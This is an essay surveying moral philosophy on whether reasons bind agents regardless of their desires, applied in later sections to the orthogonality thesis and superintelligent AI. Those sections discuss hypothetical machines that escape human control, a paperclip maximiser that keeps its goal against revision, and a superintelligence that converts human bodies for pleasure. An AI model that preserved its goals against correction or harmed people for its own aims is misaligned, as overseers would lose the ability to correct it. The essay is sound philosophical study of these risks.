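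Prichard's objection to earlier philosophers is hard to resist. Calculations about reputation, fines or dispositions cannot show that the merchant owes the money, since each of them would support cheating if the numbers changed. His own view, that our duties are obvious when we look at the situation, is less secure. Societies that approved of revenge or slavery presumably thought their duties were obvious too, and Prichard can do little more than ask them to look again. The merchant might also agree that she ought to pay but ask why that should matter to her.

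### Morality and etiquette

In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), Philippa Foot argued that a moral norm might give an agent no reason to comply if it does not serve her interests or desires. Kant had distinguished hypothetical imperatives, which apply to people because of something they want, from categorical ones, which apply regardless. "You should take the early coach" is hypothetical, and we withdraw the advice when we learn that the traveller does not want to go. We do not withdraw "You should pay your debts" when we learn that someone would rather not. Many philosophers took this difference to mean that morality gives everyone a reason to comply.

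Foot pointed out that we talk about etiquette in the same way. The rule that people should answer a third-person invitation in the third person still applies to those who think etiquette is silly, yet hardly anyone believes that they have a reason to obey it. Foot could find no good argument that morality was different. On this view, the merchant acts wrongly and her neighbours may call her a villain, but she is not irrational, because she does not defeat her own purposes.

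This seems to make morality optional. Foot thought that people who care about justice could accept this, and might even be more reliable if they saw themselves as volunteers. Her example was the people of Leningrad, who were not troubled during the siege by the thought that they might not have been devoted to their city.

The comparison with etiquette is a good reason not to infer from the word "should" that everyone has a reason to comply. It does not rule out some other argument that morality, unlike etiquette, gives everyone such a reason. Foot later changed her mind, and in *Natural Goodness* (2001) she treated acting on moral considerations as part of being practically rational.

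### Reasons and motives

In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), Bernard Williams used a general account of reasons to reach a conclusion close to Foot's earlier one. He held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation, starting from her existing motives and the correct facts, could lead her to a motive for doing it. For example, a man who wants a gin and tonic may think he has a reason to drink from a bottle he believes contains gin, but he has no such reason if the bottle contains petrol.

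The merchant could therefore have a reason she has overlooked, for example if the magistrate is the roofer's cousin. Williams also counted imagination as part of deliberation, so if picturing the roofer's family in winter would make her care about them, she may already have a reason to pay. But if no sound deliberation would lead her to pay, she has no reason to.

Williams argued that a reason must be something a person could act on. If the merchant came to believe in a reason that was unrelated to any of her motives, it is hard to see how this belief could get her to pay. He was willing to call someone like her selfish or cruel. But he thought that people who insist she also has a reason to pay want to call her irrational, and she may not be.

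Whether the knave has a reason to be honest, in Williams's sense, depends on what deliberation could motivate him to do. Christine Korsgaard pointed out in 1986 that if reasoning alone could lead any agent to honesty, whatever its motives, then every agent would have such a reason. Williams doubted that reasoning could do this, but his definition does not rule it out.

### An authority that may not exist

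Foot kept the word "wrong" and gave up the idea that everyone has a reason to avoid what is wrong. Mackie, in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), thought that the ordinary meaning of "wrong" included that idea. People who say that it is wrong to cheat the roofer mean that the merchant must not do it, whatever she wants and whatever anyone thinks. Mackie believed that nothing in the world has this kind of authority, so all such claims are false. He argued that a requirement with this authority would be unlike anything else we know of, since recognising it would be enough to tell a person what to do and move her to do it. He also thought that different ways of life explained the differences between moral codes better than some societies seeing objective values less clearly than others.

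Richard Joyce developed the argument in *The Myth of Morality* (2001). He imagines a man forced to fight as a gladiator. The rules of combat forbid him to throw sand in his opponent's eyes, and they apply to him whether he likes it or not. But if throwing sand would save his life, he has no real reason to obey them. Joyce thinks people take moral rules to have more authority than this, and that a rule without that extra authority would not be a moral rule. He accepts an account of reasons close to Williams's, so he concludes that no rule has that authority.

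Foot and Joyce could therefore agree about everything the merchant has reason to do and still disagree about whether she acts wrongly. Joyce's answer is harder to accept, because it implies that not even torture is wrong. His argument may also rule out too much, since someone who does not care about the truth still seems to have a reason to believe what the evidence supports. If reasons for belief can apply to people regardless of what they want, perhaps reasons for action can too.

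Joyce suggests that people might keep moral language as a useful fiction because it helps them resist temptation. The merchant would be glad if her neighbours did this, but she would have no reason to keep up the fiction herself when it cost her money.

### What being an agent commits one to

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard tries to ground the authority of morality in agency itself. Unlike an animal that acts on its strongest urge, a reflective agent can ask whether the urge is a good reason to act. To answer, she needs some idea of who she is, such as a merchant or a mother, but these roles give her reasons only because she endorses them. Korsgaard argues that whenever she treats something as a reason, she is therefore already valuing her own humanity, meaning her capacity to reflect and choose her own ends. Korsgaard adds that reasons are public, much as the meanings of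 words are, so the merchant cannot value this capacity in herself and ignore it in the roofer. If she cheats him, she violates a commitment she makes whenever she acts.

If this argument works, every reflective agent has a reason to be honest, whatever it wants. Its most doubtful step is the move from valuing one's own capacity to valuing everybody's. The merchant may value hers because it is hers, just as she values her own life more than a stranger's. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's reply to Korsgaard that a Caligula who wanted to maximise suffering could be perfectly coherent.

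David Enoch raised a different objection in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Even if being an agent commits one to honesty, the merchant can answer that she does not care about being an agent and would rather be a "shmagent", who lacks this commitment but is otherwise like an agent. Enoch compares agency to chess. Trying to checkmate the opponent may be part of playing chess, but this gives people no reason to try unless they have a reason to play.

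Korsgaard's defenders reply that nobody can quit agency as one quits a game, because deciding to quit is itself an exercise of agency. Enoch answers that someone who could not stop playing chess might still have no reason to win. The defenders' reply also depends on what "agency" includes. The merchant cannot escape agency if it means only having aims and choosing means to them, but agency in this sense does not seem to require honesty. Honesty is required if agency also includes respect for other people, but the merchant seems to manage without that kind of agency.

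### Reasons that need not move anyone

Enoch himself defends robust realism in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). This is a form of moral realism on which moral truths are not the kind of fact that natural science studies. A robust realist can say that the merchant has a reason to pay even if no reasoning would ever move her, just as good evidence is still good when someone refuses to believe it.

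Parfit argued that reasons do not depend on desires, using cases like that of a man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. If this man has a reason to avoid agony next Tuesday, people can have reasons that don't depend on what they want now. The roofer's loss might then give the merchant a reason too.

But the man may seem irrational for another purpose-related reason, which is that his plans conflict. Petersen describes the philosopher Sharon Street's version, in which a woman called Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows that she will be horrified that day and cancel, so she might have to hire thugs to drag her there. Street also imagines a person who becomes as calm about pain as the Buddha every Tuesday. This person's plans don't conflict, and Petersen agrees that his indifference could be coherent.

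Enoch's main argument is that people who deliberate sincerely about how to act need to assume that there are better and worse answers to find. He holds that this need justifies believing in such answers just as well as the need to explain observations justifies believing in electrons. A critic can reply that needing an assumption does not make it true. Robust realists also have to explain how anyone could know such truths, which is where the evolutionary challenges apply.

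Another problem is that a reason that could never motivate the merchant seems to be of no use to her. A realist can accept this and say that the reason still matters to the roofer. If the realist is right, the merchant has wronged him, not merely done something that other people dislike.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could occur with almost any final goal. It implies that a sufficiently intelligent machine is not guaranteed to work out what is right and then do it, though some people expect it to. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a restricted version of the thesis. Like Bostrom, he treats intelligence as skill at achieving goals. He sets moral realism aside, because observation cannot currently settle it, and asks what goals an intelligent machine could have.

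Armstrong says the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wanted to be much less efficient would not stay intelligent for long, and an agent that needed twenty years to check what its goal was could hardly function. He excludes such goals and argues that highly intelligent agents could exist with more or less any other goal. In theory, one could describe an ideal planner that maximises any specified reward. It would need an impossible amount of computing power, but a planner like it could design a practical machine with the same goal. Anyone who denies that such machines could exist must believe that a rich and determined society could try for a million years to build one and still fail.

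He then argues that if people could build a machine as intelligent as a human, they could presumably give it any goal that a human has had, and human goals vary enormously. People also pursue goals they do not share, for a wage or at gunpoint, without becoming less intelligent. A machine could work similarly, with a capable planner that cares only about its own survival and a simple monitor that would erase the planner if it stopped making paperclips.

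Armstrong imagines an Oracle, a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human) that accurately answers questions about the results of different actions. Someone could connect it to a less capable machine whose goal was to make paperclips. This machine would query the Oracle for the action that would produce the most paperclips and then take it, so the two together would behave like a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. Anyone who thinks that great intelligence always leads to morality must therefore deny that people could build such an Oracle. Yet every superintelligence needs the Oracle's skill, because it has to predict the results of its own actions.

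*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the use of arguments like these to support a much stronger claim. It points out that a machine that could have almost any goal is not equally likely to have each of them. Most developers want machines that are safe for people. A machine might also be unable to model social behaviour well without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility.

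This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the thesis as a forecast. But if most intelligent machines turned out to be honest because their developers wanted them to be, that would not show that the machines had reasoned their way to honesty.

### Learning what to want

Petersen argues that reasoning might lead even a paperclip maximiser to ethics. He begins by pointing out that it is hard to say exactly what the machine should maximise. It is unclear, for example, whether staples count as paperclips, whether objects 20 nanometres long do, or whether ordinary paperclips still count if the machine has used up all the paper and all the people who might have clipped it. Nobody could answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn much of its final goal for itself.

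Learning requires a standard of success. If a machine corrects its goal by some further standard, that standard seems to have been its real goal all along. If it has no such standard, the change is arbitrary and the machine has not learned anything. Petersen answers that coherence can be the standard. People often start with a vague aim, such as happiness, and make it more exact by finding the version that fits best with their other aims and beliefs. Williams also counted this as deliberation.

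Petersen then asks whose goals the machine would have to fit together. Its plans will fail unless it cooperates with its future selves, but a program that can copy and rewrite itself has no sharp boundary between a future self and a descendant with the same goal. He argues that there is also no sharp boundary between the machine's earlier selves and the people who designed it to pursue that goal. To find out what its goal is, the machine would therefore study what its designers wanted and learn that they wanted paperclips people could use. The designers' goals have no sharp boundary with other people's, so the machine would end up looking for a coherent way to combine everyone's goals. Petersen thinks this is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

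The weakest step in the argument is from learning what the designers wanted to wanting it too. The merchant can understand why her parents taught her to pay her debts and still not want to pay them. Also, even if a machine could not say exactly where its own goals ended and other people's began, the two could still differ, and it could give much more weight to goals that closely resembled its own.

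Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30%. The figure is low partly because his argument depends on several claims all being true. For example, if it depended on six independent claims, each 82% likely to be true, the chance that all six were true would be about 30%. He also concedes that the argument does not cover a machine whose goal is simple enough to specify completely, such as making as many objects of a precise shape and alloy as possible.

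### Whether a general intelligence would question its goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who fear superintelligent AI use "intelligence" in two senses. They mean general intelligence like ours, only greater, when they predict that machines will escape human control, but they mean skill at finding the means to a given goal when they say that intelligence can go with any goal. Someone with general intelligence can also ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. For example, an adult playing chess with a child may decide to let the child win, or stop because something more important has come up.

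A machine that plays the board game Go would be no threat if it only ever considered moves on the board. To be dangerous, it would have to realise, for example, that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could reason beyond the game in this way could not also realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking it.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a machine could consider the thought that keeping promises is better without accepting it. A more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. Whether it would conclude that keeping promises is better depends on what "better" means and whether the claim is true in that sense. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the claim may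 well be false. If it means "breaks fewer of the Ten Commandments", the machine may agree without changing its behaviour, because it doesn't care about the Ten Commandments.

Thinking about its goal would not necessarily lead a machine to change it, either. As Miller and colleagues argued, a paperclip maximiser would judge any new goal by how many paperclips adopting it would produce, and would usually keep the old one. Häggström gives an exception in which a more powerful machine orders it to switch to preserving ecosystems. If it obeys, the other machine will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, and if it refuses, the other machine will destroy it and every paperclip it finds. The paperclip maximiser changes its goal because doing so results in more paperclips.

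Müller and Cannon could point out that people sometimes reconsider and change their goals on ethical grounds. This shows that intelligence and moral reflection can occur together. But people usually have sympathy, shame and many other motives to draw on when they reflect, so their example does not show what an agent without such motives would do. Häggström suggests that people change their goals partly because they are unsure what they want.

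Häggström admits that his reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine could have a stable final goal that moral insight would not overturn. He says moral insight would overturn such a goal only if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and any such agent that knew them would have to act on them. He is sceptical of this combination, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order", but he does not rule it out. Someone who gave each part a 50% chance and thought the three were independent would give the combination a 12.5% chance.

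### Would be moved and ought to be moved

The orthogonality thesis is about what would move an intelligent agent, while Prichard and the realists are mainly concerned with what ought to move it. The positions described above combine answers to these two questions in different ways. The table applies each position to a highly intelligent agent that could safely cheat someone and has no desire that counts against doing so.

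| Position | Does it act wrongly if it cheats? | Does it have a reason not to? | Would flawless reasoning stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot in 1972 | Yes | No | No |
| Williams | We can still call it dishonest | Only if sound deliberation could give it a motive | Only if it has such a reason |
| Mackie and Joyce | No, because nothing is morally wrong | No | No |
| Korsgaard | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robust realism | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |

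Of these positions, only Korsgaard's implies that flawless reasoning would make every such agent honest. A robust realist can fully accept the orthogonality thesis and still say that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would be doing something terrible, even if it could never come to care. The thesis is therefore not evidence against objective moral truths. But such truths would make an intelligent machine safe only if they were certain to motivate it. Müller and Cannon note that Bostrom did not rely on Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone. Even if moral beliefs always provided some motivation, an agent's other desires might be stronger.

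An agent can also do the right thing for reasons unrelated to its being right. Häggström's paperclip maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems because another machine has threatened it and offered it a reward, and it would have adopted the goal of destroying them in response to the same threat and reward. Its change of goal is therefore not evidence that preserving ecosystems is right, or that the maximiser has learned anything about ethics.

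A superintelligent machine that was certain to do what is right would spare people only if sparing them were right. Häggström discusses the possibility, raised by Bostrom, that pleasure is the only thing that matters morally. A machine that knew this and acted on it would convert as much matter as it could into whatever produced the most pleasure, including human bodies, which would be an inefficient use of the material. If machines did not automatically act on moral truths, their designers could choose what the machines aimed for. Bostrom suggested that the designers might devote almost all of the accessible universe to pleasure and keep the Milky Way for humans and other animals.
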